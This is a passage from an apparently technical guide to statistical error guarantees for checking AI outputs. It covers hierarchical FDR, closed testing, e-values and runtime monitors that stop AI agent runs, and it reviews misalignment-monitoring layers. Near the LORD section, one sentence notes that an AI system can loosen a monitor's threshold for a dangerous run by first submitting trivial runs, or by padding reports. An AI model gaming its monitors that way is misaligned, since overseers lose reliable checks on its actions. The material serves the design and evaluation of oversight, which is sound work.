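*A Graphical Framework for Testing Hierarchically Structured Hypothesis Families* (Qiu, Yu and Guo, 2026) describes a similar distinction in clinical trials. In serial gatekeeping, a trial tests a later group of hypotheses only after rejecting every earlier hypothesis. In parallel gatekeeping, it can move on after rejecting at least one hypothesis in the current group. The paper's method allows both and controls the per-output error rate. Researchers have to specify the groups, and how the significance level moves between them, before testing.

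Changing "all" to "any" in the leaf-weight method would break its guarantee. With a 10% target, the sensor and the worker's report would each get a level of 0.025, and C5 would get 0.05. Suppose the worker is wrong and the sensor is right, but C5 doesn't follow from the reading. The utility could now accept C5 based on the sensor alone, so a false acceptance could start separately at the worker's report or at C5, even though they lie on the same path. Their levels add up to 0.075. With another 0.05 for errors in the valve branch, the per-output error rate could reach 12.5%.

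A simple solution is to replace the two supports with the single claim that at least one of the readings is right. This claim is false only if both readings are wrong, and twice the smaller of their two p-values is a valid p-value for it. If the p-values are 0.02 for the sensor and 0.5 for the worker's report, the combined claim has a p-value of 0.04 and passes at its level of 0.05. C5 then has only one premise, so the usual rule applies again.

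## Guarantees for the part of a report that is used

Few readers use everything a verifier accepts. An operator may read only the recommendations, and an engineer may dig only at the suspected leaks near a school. In the earlier list of ten leaks, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) accepted A to E at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 10%. One false leak among five is a false share of 20%, so an FDR of 10% allows one false leak in half of all such lists. If the false leak is always D or E, an engineer who digs only at those two sites will find no leak in 25% of her holes on average.

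Xu and colleagues point out that even keeping only the strongest claims breaks the guarantee if a reader decides how many to keep after seeing the p-values. Biologists run the same risk when they drop findings with small effects from a list that has an FDR guarantee.

An FDR bound can't cover every possible part of a list without becoming much stricter. If the list contains a false claim, a reader might pick only that claim, so the worst-case false share over all choices is 100%. The average of this worst-case share is therefore the per-output error rate. For a weaker limit, she can either decide beforehand which claims count or use bounds that differ between parts.

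### Three ways to count on a tree

Bogomolov and colleagues describe three versions of the FDR that Yekutieli defined for hypotheses arranged in a tree. The full-tree FDR counts every discovery. The level-restricted FDR counts only those at one chosen depth. The outer-node FDR counts a discovery only if no further discovery lies below it. In an argument, such a discovery is an accepted claim that no other accepted claim depends on.

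The table applies all three to the pump report. In one case, the tank sensor is stuck and the verifier accepts every claim except the restart (C8). In the other, only C8 is wrong and the verifier accepts all eight claims.

| What counts | Stuck sensor, C1 to C7 accepted | Only C8 wrong, all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Every accepted claim (full-tree) | 3 of 7 false | 1 of 8 false |
| Depth 3 only, which is C6 and C7 (level-restricted) | 1 of 2 false | 0 of 2 false |
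| Accepted end points (outer-node) | 1 of 2 false (C6, C7) | 1 of 1 false (C8) |

The outer-node FDR most closely measures errors in the conclusions people act on. When the verifier accepts C8, this rate counts only C8, which is false or unsupported if any claim in its supporting set is false. An intersection-union test accepts C8 only if every claim in that set passes. This test controls the outer-node FDR directly if the utility reports nothing when the test fails.

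Bogomolov and colleagues agree that the outer nodes may interest an individual researcher most, but they find rates for a single level easier to interpret and share. The outer-node FDR is still an average when a report has many end points. An unconnected fact, such as the date, is also an end point, so the utility should count only end points that someone will act on.

### Sections first, then claims

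Sometimes a reader uses whole sections. Bogomolov and colleagues' method, TreeBH, first decides which sections to accept and then tests the claims inside them. A section's null hypothesis is that all its claims are false, so accepting a section means only that something in it is sound. With two levels, the method has three steps:

1. Give each section a p-value. For a section with k claims, sort their p-values, multiply the one in position j by k/j, and take the smallest result. This is Simes' method.
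2. Apply BH to the sections at the target level.
3. Apply BH separately to the claims in each accepted section, at the target level multiplied by the share of sections accepted.

Suppose an inspection report has four sections, and the target is 10%.

| Section | p-values of its claims | Section p-value | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 0.004, 0.03, 0.045, 0.6 | 0.016 | the first |
| Valves | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.02 | both |
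| Tanks | 0.03, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.09 | none tested |
| Mains | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.6 | none tested |

BH accepts the sections on pumps and valves. Because these are half of the sections, TreeBH tests their claims at 5% and accepts three claims. BH on all 12 claims at once would accept six, including one about tanks, but would give no guarantee about individual sections.

TreeBH limits a *selective* error measure, which is the expected value of the average share of false claims across the accepted sections. If the accepted claim about pumps is false and both accepted claims about valves are true, this average is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, although only a third of the accepted claims are false. Each section has equal weight, so the number of sound claims in a long section doesn't dilute the errors in a short one. Adding a whole section of trivial claims would still lower the average. In deeper trees, TreeBH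 multiplies the target by the share accepted at every level on the way down, and the error measure becomes an average of averages.

With Simes' p-values and the same target at both levels, every accepted section contains at least one accepted claim. The guarantee requires certain kinds of positive dependence between the p-values. A version that holds under any dependence uses stricter levels. With Bonferroni p-values for the sections, this stricter version would accept the same two sections here but none of their claims. Bogomolov and colleagues expect the ordinary version to be adequate for many kinds of dependence in practice.

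If a crew carries out an accepted section as a single plan, it matters whether the section contains any false claim, not what share of its claims are false. TreeBH can limit the average chance that an accepted section contains a false claim, provided the p-values within a section are independent of those for the other sections. Step 3 then uses a method that controls the per-output rate, such as the Bonferroni correction. In this example, Bonferroni provides this stronger guarantee and still accepts the same three claims as BH did.

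These averages cover all the accepted sections together. They don't cover a section that an engineer picks because its findings look the most alarming.

### Calibrating with claims from the same report

Claims in the same report often share causes, so 500 labelled claims from 50 reports provide less information than 500 from separate reports. Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, develop a method for such nested data. They assume that whole reports are exchangeable and that the claims within each report are exchangeable. Under these assumptions, the conformal p-value for each claim remains valid, but Lee and Ren give an example in which applying BH to these p-values produces an FDR substantially above the target.

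Their solution uses e-values. It draws one claim at random from each of K past reports and sets a score threshold for each new report without using that report's own scores. A new claim that doesn't pass the threshold gets an e-value of 0, and a claim that passes gets

(K + 1)/(1 + F),

where F is the number of sampled past claims that are false and pass the same threshold. With 199 past reports and F = 3, the e-value is 200/4 = 50. If the utility is checking 100 new claims at a 10% target, e-BH (the e-value version of BH) accepts those with an e-value of 50 as long as there are at least 20 of them.

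The result depends on which past claims are randomly drawn. Hierarchical conformal e-values avoid this by using every past claim. For each past report, this version calculates the share of claims that are false and pass, and F becomes the sum of these shares. It also uses two slightly different thresholds to keep the e-values valid. In Lee and Ren's simulations, both versions kept the FDR within its targets, but random sampling accepted more of the sound candidates. Power depends mostly on the number of past reports, so it is better to label a few claims in each of many reports than every claim in a few reports.

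The assumptions suit a list of leaks better than an argument, because a conclusion can inherit errors from its premises and so isn't exchangeable with them. Lee and Ren also assume that the number of claims in a report is unrelated to whether those claims are sound. That assumption fails if longer reports come from harder problems. The basic guarantee covers all the accepted claims pooled together, not the recommendations among them. To cover the recommendations, the utility can use Lee and Ren's extension to whole groups, again treating each recommendation and its supporting set as one hypothesis.

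### Bounds for every part at once

A reader who can't say beforehand which claims she will use needs a bound for every possible set. In 2011, Goeman and Solari showed how to get one from *closed testing*, a method that statisticians had introduced in the 1970s to control the per-output error rate. For 95% confidence, it works as follows:

1. For every combination of claims, test at the 5% level the hypothesis that all the claims in it are false.
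2. Rule out a combination if its own test rejects and so does the test of every larger combination that contains it.
3. In any set of claims, the number of false ones is at most the size of the largest subset that step 2 did not rule out.

If three independent claims each have a p-value of 0.06, we can test combinations of them with Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and calculates how often independent false claims would produce a product that small.

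| Combination | Product of p-values | Combined p-value | Ruled out at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 0.06 | 0.06 | no |
| Two claims | 0.0036 | 0.024 | yes |
| All three | 0.000216 | 0.0097 | yes |

No single claim passes at 5%, and BH would accept none of them. But step 2 rules out any two of them both being false, so with 95% confidence at most one of the three is false. An engineer who digs at all three sites can expect to find at least two leaks, although she doesn't know in advance which two sites have them. If she digs at only one site, the bound doesn't guarantee a leak there.

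The proof depends on a single test, the one for the combination of exactly the false claims. This test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. When it doesn't reject, step 2 can't rule out this combination or any part of it. The false claims in any set the reader picks form one of those parts, so the bound from step 3 is at least as large as their number. The same test guarantees the bound for every set, so she can look at all the bounds before choosing.

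The bounds hold only if the tests of the combinations are valid. If the three claims were all false, came from the same faulty sensor and always had identical p-values, Fisher's method would reject their combination 12.3% of the time instead of 5%.

Simes' method tolerates positive dependence between the p-values of false claims. Applying it to the ten leaks at 90% confidence gives these bounds:

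| Sites the engineer chooses | Most that can be false |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 of 3 |
| A and D | 1 of 2 |
| D and E | 2 of 2 |
| A to E | 2 of 5 |
| All ten | 7 of 10 |

These bounds show that the firm evidence is for A, B and C, and that D and E could both be false. BH's 10% limit did not show this because it applies to A to E as a group. Song and colleagues' curves, described earlier, bound the false share among all claims that pass a threshold, while closed testing also covers sets that a reader chooses by location, cost or topic.

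### Using the arrows to skip combinations

Only 24 of the 255 possible combinations of bad claims can occur in the eight-claim pump report. For example, C3 can't be the only bad claim, because if the tank sensor (C3) is wrong, every claim that rests on it is unsupported. Xu and colleagues show that a closed procedure can ignore impossible combinations, which often lets it accept more claims.

The utility can test each possible combination through its first errors, which are the false claims that rest only on sound ones. If it wants 90% confidence and uses the Bonferroni correction, it rejects a combination with k first errors when at least one of them has a p-value at or below 0.10/k. With the p-values from the earlier example, it rejects every combination except the one in which only C8 is wrong.

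With 90% confidence, C1 to C7 contain no false claims. This guarantee holds whether the operator reopens the valve, refills the tank or does both. The earlier method that passed on unused levels accepted the same seven claims. With either method, the verifier needs to check only local steps, but a missing arrow can then break the guarantee.

### Extending closure to the FDR

Xu and colleagues extend closed testing from probabilities to averages such as the FDR with the *e-closure principle*, which builds on a version for the FDR alone by Goeman and colleagues. It starts with an e-value for every combination S of claims, testing the hypothesis that they are all false. At a target of a, the reader may report a set R if, for every combination S,

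(number of claims in both R and S) ÷ (number of claims in R) ≤ a × (e-value of S).

The left side is what the false share would be if S were exactly the set of false claims. When S is the actual set of false claims, its e-value averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most a. Xu and colleagues also prove the converse, that every method that controls the FDR is a special case of this rule.

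Suppose refilling the tank has an e-value of 15 and reopening the valve has an e-value of 5. The average, 10, is a valid e-value for the combination of both. At a 10% target, e-BH accepts neither, because it needs an e-value of 20 for one claim or at least 10 for each of two. The closed version allows more:

| If these are false | Limit on the false share | Report both | Report refilling only | Report reopening only |
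|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refilling | 150% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Reopening | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The operator may report both recommendations or refilling alone, but not reopening alone, because its 100% in the second row exceeds the 50% limit. She can choose between the two permitted reports after seeing the evidence. The set of all claims that she could report on their own also has a per-output error rate of at most 10%. Here, that set contains only refilling.

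Closing a method can also increase its power. On a dataset of 4,289 p-values, the closed version of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure made 275 discoveries at a 10% target, compared with 225 for the original. Closing BH adds less choice about which set to report, because the closed form that Xu and colleagues examine permits only one non-empty set, the one BH already accepts, unless BH accepts everything. They report that Goeman has since found a different closed form that improves on BH.

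### Choosing the error level afterwards

With e-values that don't depend on the target, the reader can even choose the error level after seeing the results. Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, explain that the guarantee then becomes

expected value of (false share ÷ chosen level) ≤ 1.

This would be the ordinary FDR guarantee if she fixed the level in advance. The guarantee is weaker when she chooses the level afterwards, because it doesn't limit the average false share among the reports for which she chose a particular level. Suppose she chooses 5% for one report in ten. The guarantee allows an average false share of 50% in those reports if the others contain no errors, since 0.1 × 50%/5% = 1.

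Fischer and Sechidis tested the idea on knockoffs, a method that finds relevant variables by comparing each one with an artificial copy. At a fixed level of 20%, the method has to select at least five variables or none. With only three relevant variables, it selected nothing in 1,490 of 2,000 simulations. In those runs, choosing the level afterwards led to an average of 3.27 selected variables at an average level of 31.3%. In the other 510 runs, choosing the level afterwards kept the same selections and lowered the level to 17.8% on average.

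Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, prove the corresponding result for the per-output error rate. Closed tests with ordinary p-values don't generally have this property. In one of Hartog and Lei's examples, a researcher uses Holm's procedure, a stepwise improvement on Bonferroni, and picks the smallest level at which it accepts anything. The expected value that should be at most 1 is then infinite.

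E-values are also hard to avoid when claims arrive one at a time and the reader wants a bound after each. In *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, Fischer and Ramdas (2025) study methods that bound the number of sound claims in every set seen so far, without using information about later claims. They consider methods that are *coherent*, meaning that the bounds for separate sets are consistent with each other, and *admissible*, meaning that no other method is always at least as good and sometimes better. Every such method must be a closed test built on sequences of e-values, even if its inputs are p-values.

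One of their algorithms multiplies the e-values as they arrive. At 95% confidence, each time the product reaches 20, the algorithm adds one to the number of claims known to be sound and removes the largest e-value from the product. Suppose the e-values are 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14. The first two multiply to 20, so at least one of those two claims is sound. The algorithm then removes the 5, and the other four multiply to 22.4, so at least two of the five claims are sound. e-BH would accept none of them at 5%. The multiplication is valid only if each false claim's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the e-values before it. A verifier that repeats its mistakes may not meet this condition.

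### The cost in computation and power

The number of combinations doubles with each extra claim, so 20 claims have about a million and 50 have about 10¹⁵. *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (Hemerik, 2026) reports that one closed test based on reshuffling the data is feasible only for up to about 100 hypotheses.

Many methods have shortcuts. With Fisher's or Simes' method, the combination with the largest p-values is the hardest of its size to rule out, so bounding the whole list requires testing only that combination at each size. For m claims, Xu and colleagues' closed e-BH finds its largest permitted set in a number of steps roughly proportional to m² log m. For per-output control, Hartog and Lei give fast algorithms for weighting schemes based on graphs without cycles, although the arrows in those graphs show how weight moves between hypotheses,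 not which claims are premises.

The loss of power is harder to avoid. Hartog and Lei warn that when the amount of data is fixed and good p-values are available, even the best e-values can be much weaker, and closed testing generally doesn't make up the difference. A utility that has ordinary conformal p-values and knows beforehand which claims it will use would probably do better to test those claims directly.

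Bounds that must hold with high confidence also tend to be loose. Hemerik suggests lowering the confidence to 50%, which limits the median share of false claims, whereas the FDR limits the mean. Applying Simes' method to the ten leaks at this level gives a bound of zero false claims among A to G, while at 90% it gives a bound of zero only for A, B and C. A bound that may fail half the time could be good enough for deciding where to dig first, but not for letting a control program open valves.

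## Controlling errors while the reasoning is still running

The methods so far check a finished report. But an AI agent that controls equipment may open a valve at step three and write its report at step twelve, so the utility also needs a monitor that checks each run (one attempt at a task) as it happens and can stop it. Every step gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

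Suppose a verifier flags 10% of the steps in runs that will succeed and 30% of the steps in runs that will fail, independently from step to step. If the monitor stops a run at the first flag, it stops 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, of successful 12-step runs, and 96% of successful 30-step runs. A Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this, because nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will take.

A running e-value avoids this problem. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, the reverse of the null in earlier sections, so a large e-value is evidence of failure. The e-value starts at 1. After each step, the monitor takes the verifier's response and multiplies the e-value by the probability of that response in a failing run divided by its probability in a successful run. A flag multiplies the e-value by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

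| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | pass | flag | flag | pass | flag |
| Running e-value | 0.78 | 2.33 | 7.00 | 5.44 | 16.3 |

In a successful run, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1 at every step, whatever happened before. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then gives

P(the running e-value ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a.

With a = 10%, the monitor raises an alarm when the e-value reaches 10, which happens here at step 5. The bound holds for the same reason that limits a gambler who starts with £1, bets at these odds and quits if she reaches £10. In a fair game, no rule for quitting can raise the average amount she ends with above £1, so she can't reach £10 more than 10% of the time.

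Ville's inequality gives the same bound as Markov's, but for every moment at once instead of a single moment chosen beforehand. Statisticians call such a guarantee *anytime-valid* because it holds even if the monitor checks after every step and stops at any point.

The bound has to cover runs of any length, so it is loose for short ones. On 12-step runs, an alarm limit of 10 stops only 3.3% of successful runs and catches 53% of failing ones. If the utility knew that every run had 12 steps, it could lower the limit to 5, which would stop 8.6% of successful runs and catch 63% of failing ones.

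Each bet also has to be fair given everything that came before it. If a verifier that flags one step of a successful run tends to flag the next for the same reason, multiplying by 3 each time overstates the evidence.

### How E-valuator sets its alarm

Real verifiers give scores that depend on one another in unknown ways. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, first released in December 2025, estimate the factors from past runs. Their null hypothesis is also that the run will end in a correct output. The method has five steps:

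1. Collect past runs with the verifier's score after every step and a label for whether the final output was correct. Split them into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a separate classifier for each step number. It uses the scores so far to predict whether the run will succeed.
3. Turn each prediction into a density ratio, which measures how much more likely those scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.
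4. In the second part, take only the successful runs and record the highest ratio that each one reached.
5. Set the alarm threshold near the top of these peaks.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

density ratio = (probability of failure ÷ probability of success) × (share of past runs that succeeded ÷ share that failed).

Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and after three steps the classifier gives a new run an 80% chance of failing. The ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. The second factor removes the base rate, leaving only the evidence from the scores.

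An exact ratio would be a running e-value, and the threshold could be 1/a. But the classifiers only estimate the ratio, so the method uses its peak in each run instead. A successful run triggers a false alarm at some step exactly when its peak passes the threshold. Recording the peak reduces a run's many checks to one number, which the utility can rank against the peaks of past runs.

The guarantee limits the false alarm rate with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration runs. For example, the rate is at most 10% with at least 95% probability. This requires at least 29 successful runs for setting the threshold, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. With exactly 29, the threshold is the highest of their peaks.

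This proof works for any score and doesn't use Ville's inequality. The density ratio is meant to catch more failures, because in a failing run the logarithm of the exact ratio grows on average at least as fast as the logarithm of any other running e-value.

### Power and token savings

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). They used the tool-calling agents Aviary and Octotools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the tool-calling agents by estimating their chance of success after each call, and a process reward model scored Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning.

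E-valuator kept the average false alarm rate within its target on all six datasets. The table shows HotpotQA with a target of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score, with no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated density ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a threshold set from past peaks | 12% | 36% |

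The method in the last row uses the same calibration as E-valuator but omits the density ratio, and it catches fewer than half as many failures. However, a 40% target is very lenient, since it lets the monitor stop two in five runs that would have succeeded.

Correcting the verifier's probabilities is not enough to control false alarms. In an example from the paper, a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Out of 10,000 runs, an average of 49.5 successes come from the first group and 50 from the second. A monitor that stops every run with a chance of success below 1% therefore stops about half of all successful runs.

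The token savings were modest. On MATH, stopping runs early used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, lowering accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would save about as many tokens and keep about 84% of the correct answers. In the best case Sadhuka and colleagues report, E-valuator kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Early stopping is probably more useful when the utility can use the saved tokens for a second attempt.

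### Swapping the hypotheses

E-valuator's guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. For the utility, a missed failure is a false acceptance, which is usually the more harmful mistake. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user who wants to limit missed failures can swap the two hypotheses and apply the same techniques.

After the swap, the null hypothesis is that the run will fail, and the running e-value measures evidence of success. When the e-value reaches the threshold, the monitor clears the run instead of stopping it. If the e-value never reaches the threshold, the run goes to a person. The monitor is guaranteed to clear at most a fraction a of failing runs.

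In the 12-step example, a pass now multiplies the e-value by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a flag divides it by 3. The e-value reaches 10 after ten passes in a row, and a single flag before then makes clearance impossible within the 12 steps.

| 12-step runs, limit of 10 | Original: accept unless there is an alarm | Swapped: accept only if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs accepted | 97% | 35% |
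| Failing runs accepted | 47% | 3% |
| Failing share of accepted runs, if half of all runs fail | 33% | 7% |

The same verifier produces both columns. The swapped monitor makes accepted runs much safer but sends 65% of successful runs to a person. It also can't stop a failing run early, because it only accumulates evidence for accepting a run. This is less of a problem if the utility holds back every irreversible action until the monitor has cleared the run, but then the agent can't open a valve before step ten.

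Calibration after the swap requires failing runs. These are scarce when the agent is good, so finding enough of them takes more labelling. The same is true of filters calibrated only on flawed outputs.

### A single threshold on the raw score

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time the verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The paper sets the threshold using past outputs to limit either the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm or the share of unsafe outputs that don't. The user can choose whether the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets or with high probability.

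They state that E-valuator can control only false alarms, and left it out of their tests of missed failures. Their claim holds for E-valuator as its developers tested it, but not for the swapped version.

On MATH, with answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, the high-probability version of the simple monitor caught about as many wrong answers as E-valuator. It also raised its alarms earlier, after about half the steps. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared E-valuator with a threshold on raw scores. The difference may come from the verifiers, since Schirmer and colleagues used a newer process reward model and the density ratio may add little when the raw score is already good. Their measure of delay also covers only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches extra, harder cases late in the run looks slower.

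The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With a false alarm target of about 30%, monitors that used the process reward model caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers. Monitors that used Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, caught about half.

When Schirmer and colleagues limited missed failures instead, the miss rates stayed at their targets, but strict targets led to many false alarms. False alarms were more common for Claude than for Mistral, possibly because a strong model's few errors look more like its correct work.

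In these tests, a failure counts as caught even if the alarm comes at the last step. If the agent opens the wrong valve at step three and the alarm comes at step eleven, the street is already flooded. The utility can fix this by counting a failing run as missed unless the alarm comes before the first irreversible action. A stricter threshold never delays an alarm, so this loss is still monotone in the threshold and the same calibration works.

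### Whole runs and early answers

Other methods decide whether to accept a whole run or when to stop reasoning and answer. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat a run as failed if any part of it failed, including a document search or a tool call. They combine the risk scores of the steps into

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T),

where s₁ to s_T are the scores of the T steps. Three steps with scores of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 give a run score of 0.16. The system accepts runs that score below a calibrated threshold. The guarantee limits the probability that a run is both accepted and failed, out of all runs. If the limit is 8% and the system accepts only 30% of runs, up to 27% of accepted runs can be failures.

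Checking only the final answer can miss earlier failures. In one test, a scripted agent searched for a passage, answered from it and checked whether the passage supported the answer. After Opoku and Banahene made the search harder, a method that calibrated only the final answer accepted failed runs in 12.2% of cases, above its 8% target. Scoring the whole run reduced this to 1.0% while holding back about the same share of runs (58% against 59%).

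ToolChain-CRC also has an alarm for use during the run, based on Ville's inequality. It limits false alarms as long as the risk at each step stays acceptable. The formula uses the actual loss at each step, but auditors usually label failures later, so a live alarm would have to rely on the verifier's scores. The bound would then apply to those scores.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh et al., 2026) gives a method for deciding when a model should stop reasoning. The model stops and answers if its confidence passes an upper threshold, and gives up if its confidence isn't rising fast enough. The method guarantees a limit on the error from each rule. For the first rule, the error is the share of all questions on which the model stops confidently with a wrong answer. For the second, it is the share of steps at which the model would have had the right answer, counting from the step where it gives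 up. If the model gives up at step 5 of 10 and would have been right at three of steps 5 to 10, the loss is 3/6, or 50%.

Both limits hold with high probability over the draw of the validation questions. In tests with 50 such questions, thresholds corrected for the small sample generally met their targets, while uncorrected ones often missed them. The rate of confident errors can still rise above its limit if the lower threshold mostly removes questions the model could have solved, although Wang and colleagues expect this only in extreme cases.

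Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use no labelled data. After each chunk of reasoning, their system prompts the model for its current answer and counts how many chunks in a row have produced the same one. One running e-value grows when this count is above its recent average, and the model then commits to its answer. Another grows when the count falls, and the model then abstains.

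Ville's inequality limits the chance of committing to an answer when the signal has no upward trend, but Lee and colleagues state that it does not limit the chance that the answer is wrong. A model that settles on a wrong answer and repeats it produces a real upward trend, so committing to that answer is not a false alarm under their null hypothesis.

The method still saves computation. It averaged 57% accuracy across 12 combinations of models and datasets with at most half of the tokens, while the best version of Conformal Thinking that could also give up averaged 44%. Letting the reasoning run to the end gave 73%. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step for anyone who needs a strict limit on wrong answers.

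A 10% target therefore means something different for each method. Suppose the utility monitors 1,000 runs, of which 300 will fail.

| Method | Event it limits | Out of | Failures a 10% target can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | An alarm at any step | Successful runs | 300 |
| E-valuator, swapped | Clearance at any step | Failing runs | 30 |
| Schirmer and colleagues, missed failures | No alarm by the end | Failing runs | 30 |
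| ToolChain-CRC | Acceptance of a failed run | All runs | 100 |
| Conformal Thinking | A confident stop on a wrong answer | All questions | 100, plus wrong answers given without a confident stop |
| Lee and colleagues | A commitment when the signal has no upward trend | Runs without such a trend | 300 |

### A stream of many runs

A utility that uses agents every day also makes a long series of decisions about whole runs. It can't apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which needs all the p-values at once, because it has to decide about today's restart before it has tomorrow's p-value. With online FDR methods, it makes each decision when the p-value arrives and never revises it.

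Sargsyan uses one called LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), which Javanmard and Montanari introduced. LORD treats the error level as a budget that it spends on each test and partly replenishes after each acceptance. The level for test t is

Bγ(t) + (a − B) × [γ(t − t₁) + γ(t − t₂) + …],

where

- a is the target FDR and B is the starting budget, which is smaller than a;
- t₁, t₂ and so on are the positions of earlier acceptances;
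- γ(1), γ(2) and so on are fixed weights that shrink over time and add up to 1.

Sargsyan illustrates the method with five proposed improvements to a classifier, a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.5%.

| Test | p-value | LORD level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | accepted |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.0025 | not accepted |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | accepted |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.0029 | not accepted |
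| 5 | 0.14 | 0.00093 | not accepted |

The second p-value would have passed a fixed 5% test. In the simulation where fixed 5% tests gave an FDR of 41%, LORD kept it near 1%.

To use LORD for restarts, the utility needs a p-value against the null that the run is flawed. The swapped monitor can provide one if its running e-value is valid. By Ville's inequality, 1 divided by the highest e-value in the run is then a valid p-value. Ranking the run against past failures also works, but getting a p-value as low as 0.00027 would require about 3,700 past failures.

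LORD guarantees that, at any time fixed in advance, the share of acceptances so far that are false is, on average, at most a. This guarantee requires the p-values of flawed runs to be independent of the other p-values. Runs that share a calibration set or a faulty sensor may violate that condition.

This guarantee does not protect any particular run. Suppose the utility has accepted 900 routine restarts, all sound, and ten restarts after unusual faults, all flawed. Only 10/910, or 1.1%, of the accepted restarts are flawed, well within a 10% target, yet every one accepted after an unusual fault was a mistake. LORD does limit the chance of accepting a given flawed run to that run's level, which never exceeds a in this version, but this is only a per-claim error rate.

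The level for a run also depends on what came just before it. In Sargsyan's example, the first acceptance raised the next level ninefold. An AI system can therefore loosen the test for a dangerous run by first submitting a series of trivial ones, much as it can by padding a report under BH. LORD is better suited to a stream of leads for someone to investigate than to a stream of restarts. For restarts, the utility should set a limit for each run and keep it fixed, however well the previous runs went.

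### Error figures for monitors in use

The error rates above come from benchmarks, where researchers know which runs failed, but in live use a developer has to estimate them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal AI agents. The layers are activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors.

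These tests have different denominators. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks can show what share of known bad runs the monitor misses. That figure is probably too low for real incidents, because incidents that everyone overlooked were never recorded. An audit of traffic can show what share of unflagged runs were bad, which is closer to what someone relying on the monitor wants to know. Neither figure gives the share of alarms that are false.

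The share of alarms that are false can be very high when bad runs are rare. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and flags 1% of good ones raises about 10,000 false alarms for every 90 bad runs it catches.

Layers can remove most false alarms, but can also add misses. If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, and each independently catches 90% of the bad runs it sees, four layers together catch 66%. A developer's figure for one layer therefore doesn't measure how well the whole system works. The most useful figure for an overseer is the share of bad runs in which someone intervened before the harm occurred.

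## Checking that the stated rate holds, and what it costs

Even if the proof behind a supplier's guarantee is correct, the error rate at the utility's own plant can be several times the stated rate. The proof assumes that the new cases resemble the calibration cases and that the labels are right, and the utility has to check both assumptions. It should start with the check that takes the least work, because labelling hundreds of reports is wasted effort if nobody can meet the target.

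### Is the target within reach?

Suppose a share μ of outputs is wrong before any checking, and the utility wants at most a share a of the accepted outputs to be wrong. Let p be the share it accepts. Wrong outputs that it accepts make up at most ap of the total. Wrong outputs that it withholds make up at most 1 − p, which happens if everything it withholds is wrong. These two groups contain all the wrong outputs, so

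μ ≤ ap + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − a)/(1 − a).

With μ = 0.40 and a = 0.05, the utility must withhold at least 0.35/0.95, or 36.8%, of its reports. That minimum is enough only if every withheld report is wrong. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong reports and 90% of sound ones would withhold 420 of every 1,000 reports and still miss the 5% target, because 40 of the 580 accepted reports (6.9%) would be wrong.

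If the 5% limit means that at most 5% of all reports can be both wrong and accepted, the utility must withhold at least 35% of all reports. If it means that at most 5% of the wrong reports can be accepted, the minimum rises to 38%.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that this floor holds for any method and any size of calibration set. A better reasoner can lower the floor, while a better verifier can only bring the utility closer to it. When Kotte had models pick out names in news articles, the average error fell from 42% with a 3-billion-parameter model to 24% with a 72-billion-parameter one. At a 10% target, that lowers the floor from 35.6% to 15.6%.

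At the other extreme, a verifier's scores may carry no information about which outputs are wrong. Accepted outputs are then wrong as often as outputs overall, whatever the threshold, so the only way to meet the target is to accept nothing.

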